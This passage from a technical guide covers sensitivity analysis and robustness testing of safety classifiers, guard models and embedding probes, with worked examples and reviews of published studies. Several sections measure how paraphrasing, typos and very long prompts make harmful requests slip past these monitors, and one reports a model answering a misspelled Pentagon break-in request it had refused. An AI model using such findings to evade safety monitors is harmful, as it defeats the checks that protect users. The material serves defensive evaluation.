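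A related method averages squared slopes instead of steps. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) shows how these averages set upper limits on a feature's share of the output variance. The limits take little computation but can be loose. In Francom and Nachtsheim's test, 200 runs correctly showed that two inputs had no influence, but the upper limit for the most important input was 1.6, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1.

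### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the output. The first-order index of a feature is the share of variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that feature's value. The total index is the share that would remain if someone learned all the others:

S_j = Var(E[f | x_j]) / Var(f)

T_j = E[Var(f | all features except x_j)] / Var(f)

When the features are independent, T_j equals S_j plus the share of every interaction that involves feature j. In the example, each standardized feature has a variance of 1, so it contributes the square of its weight to the variance of the logit:

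Var(logit) = 1.2² + 0.8² + 0.4² = 1.44 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 2.24

The first-order indices are 1.44/2.24, 0.64/2.24 and 0.16/2.24, or 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. They add up to 1 and equal the total indices, because a sum has no interactions. Squaring exaggerates the differences between features, so weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 give indices in the ratio 9 : 4 : 1.

Few classifiers allow such a calculation on paper, so evaluators estimate the indices by sampling. They draw two sets of n inputs, A and B. For each feature j, they build a mixed set that takes feature j from B and everything else from A. The mixed set and B share only feature j, so the covariance of their outputs estimates the numerator of S_j. The mixed set and A differ only in feature j, so half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the numerator of T_j. This takes n(d + 2) runs of the classifier.

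The sample size n has to be large. Iooss and Lemaître report that estimating one input's index with an uncertainty of 10% usually takes about 10,000 runs. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) gives a minimum of 14,000 runs for a model with 12 inputs, about a hundred times as many as a Morris analysis needs. Estimating an index for every combination of features would take about 2^d · n runs, according to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025), so most analyses estimate only first-order and total indices.

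| Method | Runs | 3 features | 66 features | 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | d + 1 | 4 | 67 | 4,097 |
| Flip search or sweep, 10 runs per feature | 10d | 30 | 660 | 40,960 |
| Morris, 10 repetitions | 10(d + 1) | 40 | 670 | 40,970 |
| Sobol first-order and total, n = 1,000 | 1,000(d + 2) | 5,000 | 68,000 | 4,098,000 |

The 66 features are those of the sepsis alarm, and 4,096 is a common embedding length. The first two rows give the number of runs for one input, so 1,000 inputs need 1,000 times as many, while the Morris and Sobol rows cover the whole population. The compute per run also varies. Millions of runs of a linear probe on stored embeddings take little compute, but each run of a guard model is a full pass through a language model.

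When a classifier takes a lot of computation to run, the evaluator can fit an emulator, a fast statistical model, to a limited number of real runs and compute the indices on it instead. In Francom and Nachtsheim's test, indices from an emulator built on 1,000 runs matched those from two million direct runs. Iooss and Lemaître fitted an emulator to 100 runs of a flood model, and none of the ten indices was off by more than 4.3 percentage points. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) proposes fitting such a model to existing records when nobody can run the system on new inputs, and computing first-order indices from that model. The result describes the real classifier only as well as the fitted model does.

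A Sobol index depends on the spread of the features as well as on the classifier. If the spread of feature 3 doubled, its contribution to the variance would rise from 0.16 to 0.64 and its index from 0.07 to 0.24, with no change to the classifier. Indices computed on last year's data can therefore rank the features wrongly for this year's data.

### Score, logit and verdict

Sobol indices change when the output is transformed nonlinearly, so a classifier's score and logit have different indices. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend the delta index for cases where this matters. It measures how much the whole distribution of the output changes when one feature is fixed, and it stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the output values. On their metal model, it also ranked second an input that the Sobol indices ranked third.

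A hospital or a chatbot company acts on the classifier's verdict, not on its score or logit. Suppose message length moves the scores of harmless messages between 0.01 and 0.30 while the threshold is 0.9. Length might then account for most of the variance in the score without changing any verdict. An analysis of the verdict leaves out such movement. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) describes how to do this for engineering models. The evaluator replaces the output with 1 if it exceeds the threshold and 0 if it does not, then computes the indices as before. If p is the share of inputs flagged, the variance to divide among the features is p(1 − p).

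For the example, with independent and normally distributed features, the results are:

| Output | First-order indices | Total indices | Share due to interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.64, 0.29, 0.07 | 0.64, 0.29, 0.07 | 0 |
| Verdict, threshold 0.5 (37% flagged) | 0.44, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.77, 0.50, 0.25 | 34% |
| Verdict, threshold 0.9 (3.6% flagged) | 0.29, 0.08, 0.01 | 0.89, 0.65, 0.34 | 62% |

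The verdict has many interactions between features, even though the logit has none. A change in feature 3 can change the verdict only if the other two features have already brought the logit close to the threshold. Raising the threshold makes the interactions larger because more features have to push the logit up together to produce a flag. Feature 3 explains 7% of the variance in the logit but is involved in a third of the variance in the verdict at a threshold of 0.9, so its small effect on the logit is not a good reason for an evaluator to drop it.

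Iooss and Lemaître's flood model shows a similar effect. They analysed how far a river rises above its dyke and the total cost of the dyke and any flood. The water level responded to its inputs almost linearly and without interactions. The cost counts every flood as a loss of one million euros, however deep the water, and interactions account for about 14% of its variance. A linear regression attributed none of the variance in cost to the dyke's height, although the height's total Sobol index was 18%.

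Sensitivity indices for the verdict are hard to estimate when flags are rare, because most runs return 0. A simpler measure is the share of verdicts that a realistic error would flip. If feature 1 always read a quarter of a standard deviation too high, 7.8% of the example's verdicts would change at a threshold of 0.5. The same error would change 4.9% of verdicts for feature 2 and 2.5% for feature 3. All of these flips occur in inputs with small margins, so gradients and flip distances are worth computing for those inputs first. A nonlinear classifier may respond to quite different features on those inputs than on clear cases.

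### Correlated features

Everything so far has assumed that the features vary independently, but patients with a fever also tend to have a fast pulse. Suppose features 1 and 2 of the example have a correlation of 0.6. Because their weights have opposite signs, their contributions partly cancel:

Var(logit) = 2.24 + 2 · 0.6 · 1.2 · (−0.8) = 1.09

The variance has halved, and the indices of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07 no longer describe it. Dividing the old contributions by the new variance does not correct them, because feature 1 alone would then account for 132% of the variance.

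Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derive exact formulas for a linear model in which two of three features are correlated. They allow the example to be worked out in full:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indices that assume independence | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| First-order index | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
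| Total index | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 1.37 |
| Shapley effect | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Feature 2 has a first-order index close to zero. When it rises by 1, its own weight lowers the logit by 0.8, but feature 1 tends to rise by 0.6 at the same time, which adds 0.72. Knowing feature 2 alone therefore barely helps predict the logit. Its total index is still 0.38, because feature 2 improves the prediction considerably once the other features are known. When features are independent, a gap between the first-order and total index indicates an interaction, but this model has no interaction, and the gap comes from the correlation between features 1 and 2.

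The number to use depends on the kind of shift. A broken sensor changes feature 2 without changing feature 1, so the logit moves by the full 0.8 per standard deviation, and the flip distances calculated earlier still hold. A change in the population is likely to move both features together, in which case the logit barely moves. A shift can also weaken or remove the correlation between the features. At a threshold of 0.9, the example classifier flags about 0.5% of inputs when the correlation is 0.6 and 3.6% when it is zero, even though each feature's own distribution is the same in both cases.

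The simplest remedy is to put features 1 and 2 in one group and feature 3 in another. The first group accounts for 85% of the variance and the second for 15%. Because the groups are independent, ordinary Sobol indices are valid again, and the analysis needs only n(g + 2) runs for g groups, but it gives no separate figures for the features within a group.

Shapley effects divide the variance within a group among its features. The method comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among its members. The evaluator adds the features one at a time, records how much more of the variance each one explains when added, and averages these amounts over every possible order. In the example, feature 1 explains 0.48 if it comes before feature 2 and 0.85 if it comes after, so its Shapley effect is their average, 0.66. The effects are never negative and always add up to 1.

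The number of orders grows very fast with the number of features. The exact method described by Il Idrissi and colleagues needs about d! · (d − 1) batches of runs, which is 12 for three features and almost 33 million for ten. Sampling the orders at random reduces the number of runs. Iooss and Prieur used 10,000 random orders for a model with 11 inputs, which took 300,000 runs. That many runs was feasible only on an emulator, which they fitted to 500 runs of the real model. If the classifier is close to linear and the features are close to normally distributed, exact formulas exist, and *Gaussian linear approximation for the estimation of the Shapley effects* (2020) uses their results as estimates for models that are not quite linear.

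First-order indices and Shapley effects both rely on conditional sampling, which fixes some features and draws the rest from the values they take given the fixed ones. In the example, if feature 1 is 1, feature 2 has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. This avoids testing the classifier on combinations that never occur, such as a vigorous pulse in a patient with almost no blood pressure. But conditional sampling requires a known joint distribution, which real features rarely follow. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a substitute that uses the most similar cases in existing data and needs no new runs.

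The method can be inaccurate, as a flood example from Il Idrissi and colleagues suggests. They simulated 200,000 years, in which the river rose above the dyke 0.45% of the time, and computed each input's share of the variance in whether it did so. The length of the river stretch received about 12%, although it varied by no more than 0.2% and can hardly affect the water level. A likely explanation is that the "similar" cases were not similar enough, so the method attributed variation from other inputs to the length. Il Idrissi and colleagues instead attribute the large shares of such minor inputs to interactions, which is less likely.

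Correlations can change which features an analysis finds important. Iooss and Prieur studied a simulation of ultrasonic weld inspection in which seven of the 11 inputs, the orientations of the metal's grains, had correlations of up to 0.96. An earlier study had treated all the inputs as independent and attributed more than 9% of the variation to one of the metal's elastic constants. Iooss and Prieur attributed less than 3% to that constant, and fixing it together with two other minor inputs reduced the variance by only 5.3%. They also used a different index and different input distributions, so the correlations may not explain the whole change. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists highly correlated inputs among the things that explanation methods in general still handle badly.

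### Embedding coordinates and named changes

An embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, while Iooss and Lemaître put the practical limit for quantitative global methods at a few tens of inputs. For a linear probe, the main obstacle is that a single coordinate is a poor unit of analysis. Coordinates are usually correlated, the axes are largely arbitrary, and no real event changes just one coordinate, since replacing a word in a message changes nearly all of them. The number of runs matters less because the probe's logit has a formula.

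The Sobol indices in this example depend on the choice of axes as well as on the classifier. We can rotate the space of the three independent features so that the first axis points along the weights, and rotate the weights in the same way. Every input then keeps its logit and its verdict, but the indices change from 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07 to 1, 0 and 0.

*A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study* (Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) applied several methods to a network that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The methods ranked the pixels differently, and the choice of method mattered most for the top 84 pixels in each ranking. Of these sets, the one selected by Morris screening allowed the most accurate classification.

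A better approach is to choose a change that can happen to the input and treat its size as the feature. *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos* (Bahr, Poßner and colleagues, 2025) does this for two factory classifiers. The first is a standard image network, ResNet18, fine-tuned on 26,666 pictures to sort photographs of aluminium welds into good welds and five kinds of defect. The researchers made 1,000 altered copies of one photograph, simultaneously varying brightness from zero to twice the original, rotation from −30° to 30° and tilt from −20° to 20°. They converted the network's output for each copy to a logit, fitted a polynomial in the three variables and computed Sobol indices from its coefficients.

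| Source of variation | Share of variance in the logit |
|---|---|
| Tilt alone | 0.37 |
| Brightness alone | 0.17 |
| Rotation alone | 0.11 |
| Brightness with tilt | 0.16 |
| Rotation with tilt | 0.10 |
| Brightness with rotation | 0.03 |
| All three together | 0.06 |

Adding up every row that involves it gives tilt a total index of 0.69, compared with 0.42 for brightness and 0.30 for rotation. About 35% of the variance comes from interactions, which one-at-a-time sweeps would have missed. (The paper's text gives brightness and rotation an influence of 0.03 each, but in its table 0.03 is the share of their interaction.)

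The second classifier checks the brand emblems on cars in BMW's plants. Bahr and colleagues changed the physical scene, using an adjustable lamp and an angle scale, and took 100 photographs. Rotation accounted for 0.37 of the variance, brightness for 0.23 and their interaction for 0.40. These figures are less precise than those for the welds, because the polynomial had a relative error of 0.23 rather than 0.057.

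Both results depend on the ranges chosen. A brightness of zero gives a black picture, and a plant with steady lighting would never come near that. A range that matched the plant would be narrower and give brightness a smaller share. The weld indices also describe a single photograph, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether they hold for others. An evaluator could repeat the analysis on a sample of pictures with small margins, using the lighting and camera angles recorded in the plant. The indices would then show which of the changes that occur there most affects doubtful cases.

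### Sensitivity and causes

A sensitivity index measures how much a feature affects a classifier's output, not whether the feature causes the danger the classifier is meant to detect. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) trained a small network to recognize diabetes from eight measurements. Glucose, body mass index and age had the highest Sobol indices, computed from 65,536 sample points. Networks retrained on these three features and insulin were right about 80% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the network using all eight features and 69% for networks using the other four.

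This is good evidence that the four features carry most of the useful information. Miao and Matveev also describe the top three as factors "influencing diabetes", but the analysis cannot show that they influence it. Doctors diagnose diabetes by high blood glucose, so it is more a sign of the disease than a cause. Several patients in the data have an insulin value of 0, which probably means that nobody measured it. The network may therefore respond partly to whether a doctor ordered the test.

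Iooss and Prieur prove that when features are correlated, a feature the model does not use can have a Shapley effect above zero. If the output depends only on feature 1, and feature 2 has a correlation of ρ with feature 1, feature 2 receives a share of ρ²/2, which is 18% at a correlation of 0.6 and 50% at a correlation of 1. Its total Sobol index is zero, so computing both measures reveals the problem. Il Idrissi and colleagues advise checking the correlations and removing unused inputs before the analysis.

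Conversely, a real cause has a total Sobol index of zero if the classifier does not use it or if the other features already determine its value.

The difference matters most when conditions change. A sepsis alarm's score might depend partly on whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture, since doctors order one when they suspect an infection. Cancelling the order would lower the score without making the patient safer. If the hospital then began ordering cultures for everyone on admission, the feature would stop separating sick patients from healthy ones, and the scores of healthy patients would rise. An evaluator can see from a high sensitivity index how much damage such a change could do, but needs to know the hospital to judge whether the link between the feature and the danger will last.

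## Testing text classifiers on changes that real users make

Chatbot users reword their requests, mistype them, paste them into long documents or write in styles that the training data lacked. An evaluator can make such changes to the text and run it through the language model to produce the shifted features.

### Matched pairs

The evaluator chooses a change that should not affect the right answer, such as rephrasing a sentence, and applies it to messages with known labels. The evaluator then checks that the altered messages still mean the same thing, because a different verdict may be correct if the meaning has changed. Finally, the evaluator runs the classifier on both versions of each message.

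The evaluator measures flipped verdicts and error rates separately. A classifier might flag 900 of 1,000 harmful messages, then, after they are reworded, miss 40 of those 900 and catch 30 it had missed before. Its true positive rate would fall only from 90% to 89%, but 7% of its verdicts would have flipped. These flips matter because someone whose harmful request fails can reword it and try again.

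A flip rate also depends on how many versions of each message the evaluator tries. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of flipping the verdict, about 5% of messages will flip when the evaluator tries one paraphrase per message, and about 40% will flip at least once when the evaluator tries ten.

The harmless messages need the same alterations as the harmful ones, since a change can raise their scores too. Testing with the old threshold shows how the classifier would perform for users without any adjustment. Resetting the threshold so that the false positive rate returns to a chosen level, such as 1%, shows how much of the loss remains after adjustment. Setting the new threshold reliably takes a large test set, because with 1,000 harmless messages, a 1% threshold depends on the ten highest scores.

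### Rewording

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models on paraphrased chatbot answers. Qwen 1.5, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written text for research on hate speech. The same model rephrased each answer several times and judged whether each new version kept the meaning. The guard models then scored every version, with 1 meaning safe and a threshold of 0.5.

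An answer counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase got a different verdict from the original. The table shows the percentage of answers that flipped, sorted by the original's score.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
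| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

A flip in the first column can let a harmful answer through, but the rates there are probably based on very few answers. Pinneri and Louizos do not give the number of answers in each bin. However, the six rates match 1/2, 3/4, 3/5, 5/14, 7/18 and 17/32. Bins with several hundred answers would rarely all produce such simple fractions, so these bins probably held a few dozen answers at most. If 35.7% means that 5 of 14 answers flipped, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 65%. By contrast, a rate of 0.06% is possible only with more than 1,500 answers.

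An average that weights the three bins equally is therefore a poor summary of the flip rate. Pinneri and Louizos report such an average, 27.9%, for the larger Granite model. The smallest counts that fit the model's three rates are 3 flips in 5 answers, 57 in 242 and 1 in 1,539. Together, these would be 61 flips in 1,786 answers, or 3.4%.

Some of the flips may also be due to changes in meaning. In one example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence lets authorized people in, so a different verdict is reasonable.

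Pinneri and Louizos tested the judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted, 64% had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. Raising its precision above 90% required a cutoff so strict that the judge found only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

But precision depends on how common equivalent pairs are, and they made up only a quarter of that benchmark. The judge accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs and 10% of the non-equivalent pairs. If 80% of Qwen's paraphrases kept the meaning, these rates would give a precision of 96%. This assumes that Qwen judges its own paraphrases as well as it judges other people's sentences, which is doubtful, because a model that misreads a sentence while rewriting it may misread it again while judging. Having people check a sample of the pairs would test this assumption.

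A smaller test, using refusals that people had written and checked, provides better evidence that real flips occur. The larger Llama Guard gave every wording an average score above 0.95. But on at least one prompt, its scores for "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" and the reference refusal differed by 0.96. (The same refusal can get different scores because the guard model also reads the prompt.) Such large changes seem to be rare, which fits the low flip rates in the table's last column.

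### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned the guard models to give all versions of an answer the same score. For each set of n paraphrases with scores p, they chose a target t and minimized the average distance from it:

loss = (1/n) · Σ |p − t|

The method needs no human labels, but its results depend heavily on the choice of target. Using the average score as the target produced some of the lowest flip rates, but it did so by raising scores until no answer counted as confidently unsafe. Accuracy also fell slightly. A classifier that labels every answer safe never flips, so a flip rate means little without error rates.

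Their preferred target depends on how the scores are distributed. They convert the scores to logits and check whether a few versions lie far from the rest. If a few look much safer than the others, the target is the 25th percentile, and if a few look much less safe, it is the 75th. When the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th, which leans slightly towards unsafe. With this target, the six models' accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels. Both sizes of ShieldGemma were still right less than half the time, so their greater consistency is of little use.

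To test whether the training helped beyond Qwen's way of rephrasing, Pinneri and Louizos tried four new styles, including legalese and pirate talk. Flip rates among confidently unsafe answers fell for all six models. Among confidently safe answers, they rose for three models, from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard, from 13.3% to 17.0% for the smaller one, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite model. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains carry over to new styles, but the evidence is mixed for safe answers.

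The comparison can also mislead because training changes the scores and so moves answers between bins. Temperature scaling, for example, divides every logit by the same number, so it cannot change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Yet Pinneri and Louizos report that it cut ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous bin from 50% to 3%. They divided the logits by 5, which turns a score of 0.95 into 0.64, so many stable answers probably moved into the ambiguous bin and lowered its flip rate. Grouping the answers by their scores before training, and keeping those groups fixed, would avoid the problem.

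### Typing errors

Typos are easier to test than paraphrases because a program can generate them and they usually keep the meaning intact. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard in 100 prompts and compared the embeddings token by token in three language models. At the mistyped token, the embedding turned by 43° to 56° on average, while its length stayed about the same. Ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remained.

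How much a typo harms a probe depends on how close the typo is to the tokens the probe reads. Many probes read only the last token of the user's message. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typo ten tokens earlier rotated that token's embedding by 4.7°. Changing a final question mark to a period rotated the embedding by 7.9°, and changing the question mark to a slash rotated it by 26.4°. For comparison, the last-token embeddings of two different prompts were 34.6° apart on average. In a short message every word is near the end, and misspelling "France" as "Crance" in a question about its capital rotated the last token's embedding by 44°.

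David and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last token, using 168,440 harmful and harmless messages from 29 datasets. To measure how small errors affect the probe's verdicts, they made up to five in each test message, such as a typo in the last word, a stray capital or a missing final period. The errors altered an average of 3.3 characters per message.

| | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|
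| AUC | 0.998 | 0.9925 |
| True positive rate at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| True positive rate at 5% false positives | 99.5% | 96.7% |

The share of attacks missed at a false positive rate of 1% rose from 2.6% to 14.6%, but the AUC fell by only 0.55 points. The AUC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so a 12-point drop in the true positive rate over the lowest 1% of that range lowers the AUC by only 0.12 points. Resetting the threshold would not reverse the drop, because David and colleagues had already reset it to flag 1% of the harmless messages with errors.

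Most users would cause less damage than this, because the errors here are clustered near the end of the message, where the probe reads. David and colleagues describe the combination as a stress test and do not claim that it matches real typing.

They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check whether the alterations preserved the prompts' meaning. It compared the language models' answers to the clean and altered versions of 100 prompts, and judged that the model had understood the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs. Half of those pairs came from a harsher test with a typo in every second word, where the errors sometimes changed the language model's behaviour. For example, Llama refused a correctly spelled request for help with breaking into the Pentagon, but answered the misspelled version with general information about the building's security. Heavy typing errors can therefore weaken the probe and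 the model's refusals at the same time.

Probes that used more of the message were much more robust to errors near the end. The table gives the percentage-point change in the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Tokens read | How the probe combines them | Errors near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | No combination needed | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Last 16 | Plain average | −0.9 | −4.5 |
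| All | Small neural network on each token, then plain average | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All | Average with learned weights | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All | Highest values | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A more flexible classifier does not solve the problem by itself. A small neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe. Averaging over the whole message worked best when errors were near the end but worst when they were everywhere, because a plain average cannot give less weight to misspelled words. The evaluator therefore has to test both patterns.

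David and colleagues also found a repair for probes that read a single token. They append a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message, read the embedding at the end of that text, and discard the text before the language model answers. By that point, most of a typo's effect has faded. A probe retrained at this position detected 98.65% of attacks in messages with errors, 0.6 points less than in messages without them. When the original probe was trained on mistyped messages instead, it still lost 3.7 points. The extra text adds less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

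The repair worked less well on datasets that were absent from the training data. The probe's true positive rate on clean messages was 47.2% with the added text and 38.9% without it. But typos lowered the rate by 4.5 points with the added text and 3.5 points without it, so the added text no longer protected against them.

### Long prompts

Rewording and typos barely change a message's length, but people also paste whole documents and code repositories into a chatbot, and a harmful request can then make up a tiny part of the prompt. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini only on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. They placed requests for cyberattacks before, after or between code repositories, and built harmless prompts in a similar way, with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens.

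The simplest probe averages over all tokens, so a long prompt dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens with an average logit of 6, and all other tokens average −2. In a message of 100 tokens, the logit is

(50 · 6 + 50 · (−2)) / 100 = 2

and the score is 0.88. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request moves the logit from −2 to −1.9996, and the score stays at 0.12.

An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. Even if each harmful token counted 3,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the 50 harmful tokens would have only about 14% of the total weight in the long prompt.

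Taking the maximum avoids dilution, since the highest-scoring token stays the highest however much harmless text surrounds it. Kramár and colleagues introduced MultiMax, which has several sets of learned weights, called heads, and adds up the highest value for each head.

The cost is more false alarms, because a long harmless prompt gives the probe many chances to find one token with a high score. If each harmless token has a probability q of exceeding the threshold by itself, and tokens are independent, a prompt of n tokens causes a false alarm with probability

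1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at one in a million, this is 0.01% for 100 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. One odd token is less likely to raise a window's average above the threshold, but a harmful phrase still can, and text outside the window does not dilute the phrase's effect.

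| Probe, trained on short prompts | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (weighted average) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest average of ten tokens (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the plain average missed 229 and the selected design missed 7. That difference is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 3.0% and 0.4% is only six attacks. The thresholds came from short prompts, so a separate threshold for long ones might reduce MultiMax's false alarms but make it miss more attacks.

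Training on long prompts works too. An attention probe trained on them missed 1.3% of the long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.2%. However, its training cost was 22 times as high, largely because the embeddings of such long prompts do not fit in the processors' memory.

The selected design solved the length problem but still missed 26% of the attacks that unfold gradually over several turns, compared with 63% for the plain average. Taking a maximum is also the wrong choice for some tasks. McKenzie and colleagues found that averages generally did better than maxima in probes that look for high-stakes conversations. This is probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context, whereas a request for a cyberattack can fit in one sentence.

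An evaluator can test how length and position affect a classifier by placing the same harmful request at the start, middle and end of harmless documents of increasing length. The evaluator should also measure the false positive rate on the documents alone, since a classifier that flags every long prompt would catch all the attacks.

### Holding out whole datasets

Matched pairs change one property at a time, but a new product or group of users changes many at once, including some the evaluator would not think of. Before deployment, the closest substitute for such a shift is a test dataset from a source that contributed nothing to the training data.

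When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, the AUC for four language models was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower than in ordinary cross-validation. The drop for Llama-3.1-8B was one of the smaller ones. For individual datasets, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight or removing the directions in the embeddings that best identify the dataset. The best remedy raised accuracy by 0.7 points on average. Removing the directions lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, which suggests that these directions also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious.

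When David and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their 29 datasets, the AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe design. For the linear probe on the last token, the true positive rate at 1% false positives was 38.9%, compared with 97.4% in cross-validation. The two figures do not cover the same datasets, because only seven of the 29 sources contain both harmful and harmless messages. Still, the gap is several times the 12-point drop caused by typing errors. On one unseen dataset of harmless conversations with software tools, all five probe designs flagged more than 97% of the messages.

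The attention probe had an average AUC of 0.918 when David and colleagues computed it for each dataset separately, but its AUC was 0.810 when they pooled the scores from all seven. The probe mostly ranked harmful messages above harmless ones within each dataset, but a score that was high for one dataset could be ordinary for another. A single threshold for all the datasets would therefore work badly, so an evaluator should report both figures.

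A contest on safety classification shows how far results can fall when several properties change together. The multilingual model in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, whose score fell by almost half between validation and test, had to judge written reasoning by AI systems. The training texts were 8,000 to 12,000 characters long and in one language. The test texts averaged 424 characters and came in more than 15 languages. (The score is the average of the F1 for safe texts and the F1 for unsafe ones, so the test result of 0.448 is about what guessing would achieve.)

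The validation scores also led to the wrong choice of model. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies scored lower in validation, at 0.793 compared with 0.834, but higher in the test, at 0.500. The paper claims that the best model in validation was the worst in the test, but two other methods in its results had lower test scores.

Counting how often each feature occurs in new data reveals features that have disappeared, and it requires no labels. In a related task from the same contest, recognizing AI-written solutions, 93.6% of the training texts contained a "Final Answer" marker, but none of the test texts did. This check does not work for embeddings, because every coordinate always has a value.

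### Improving results on new sources

Adding text after the user's message can help a classifier handle unfamiliar datasets as well as typos. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested what that text should contain, using 13 benchmarks and three language models. An instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the AUC on held-out datasets by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, whose AUC was already high.

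The choice of labels hardly mattered. Asking the model to sort messages into classes "A" and "B", without explaining them, raised the AUC by 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. Telling the model only to read the message carefully had little effect on average, though it lowered the AUC on one dataset from 83 to 63. Asking the model to classify at all seems to make harmful and harmless messages easier to separate in the embeddings. The gains from classification prompts are small compared with the drops of 8 to 16 points that Fomin found, although the benchmarks differ.

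McKenzie and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained their probes entirely on synthetic conversations and tested them on six datasets of other kinds, including medical notes and real chatbot conversations. The average AUC was more than 0.91, which they described as robust generalization. Fomin's probes on the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, had an AUC of 0.910 on held-out datasets, so the choice of model does not explain the difference in their conclusions.

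The two results are almost the same, at about 0.91. Fomin compares this with the 0.996 from cross-validation and sees a large drop, while McKenzie and colleagues compare it with other monitors and find that their probe matches much larger models. Results are also similar at a strict false positive rate of 1%, where McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% and David and colleagues' linear probe caught 38.9% on unseen sources.

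McKenzie and colleagues' training data probably helped. GPT-4o wrote both the high-stakes and the low-stakes examples in many tones, lengths and languages, so a probe could not separate them by recognizing their source, as it can when every example in one dataset is malicious. The researchers also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor".

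Other choices made the test easier. The test sets left out ambiguous conversations, which raises the AUC because borderline cases are the hardest to rank. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so "high-stakes" meant the same thing in both. Fomin's datasets, by contrast, come from different teams and cover different kinds of attack, so part of the drop may come from a change in what counts as malicious.

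Adding a few labelled examples from the new source was the most effective remedy in these studies. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 such examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the probes, and that with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. The synthetic data still helped even with 256 real examples. These gains apply to the sources that supplied the examples, so a classifier that moves to another product or user group will need new ones.

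## Finding and bounding the worst change in the population

An evaluator often has no labelled examples from the hospital or user group that a classifier will serve next. If the new population will contain familiar kinds of cases in different proportions, the evaluator can use the existing test data alone to estimate the new error rate and to find which change in proportions would raise it most.

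### Reweighting the test data

Suppose a classifier screens messages to a chatbot. It misjudges 2% of the English messages, which make up 90% of the total, and 20% of the messages in other languages, which make up the other 10%. Its overall error rate is

0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 0.20 = 0.038

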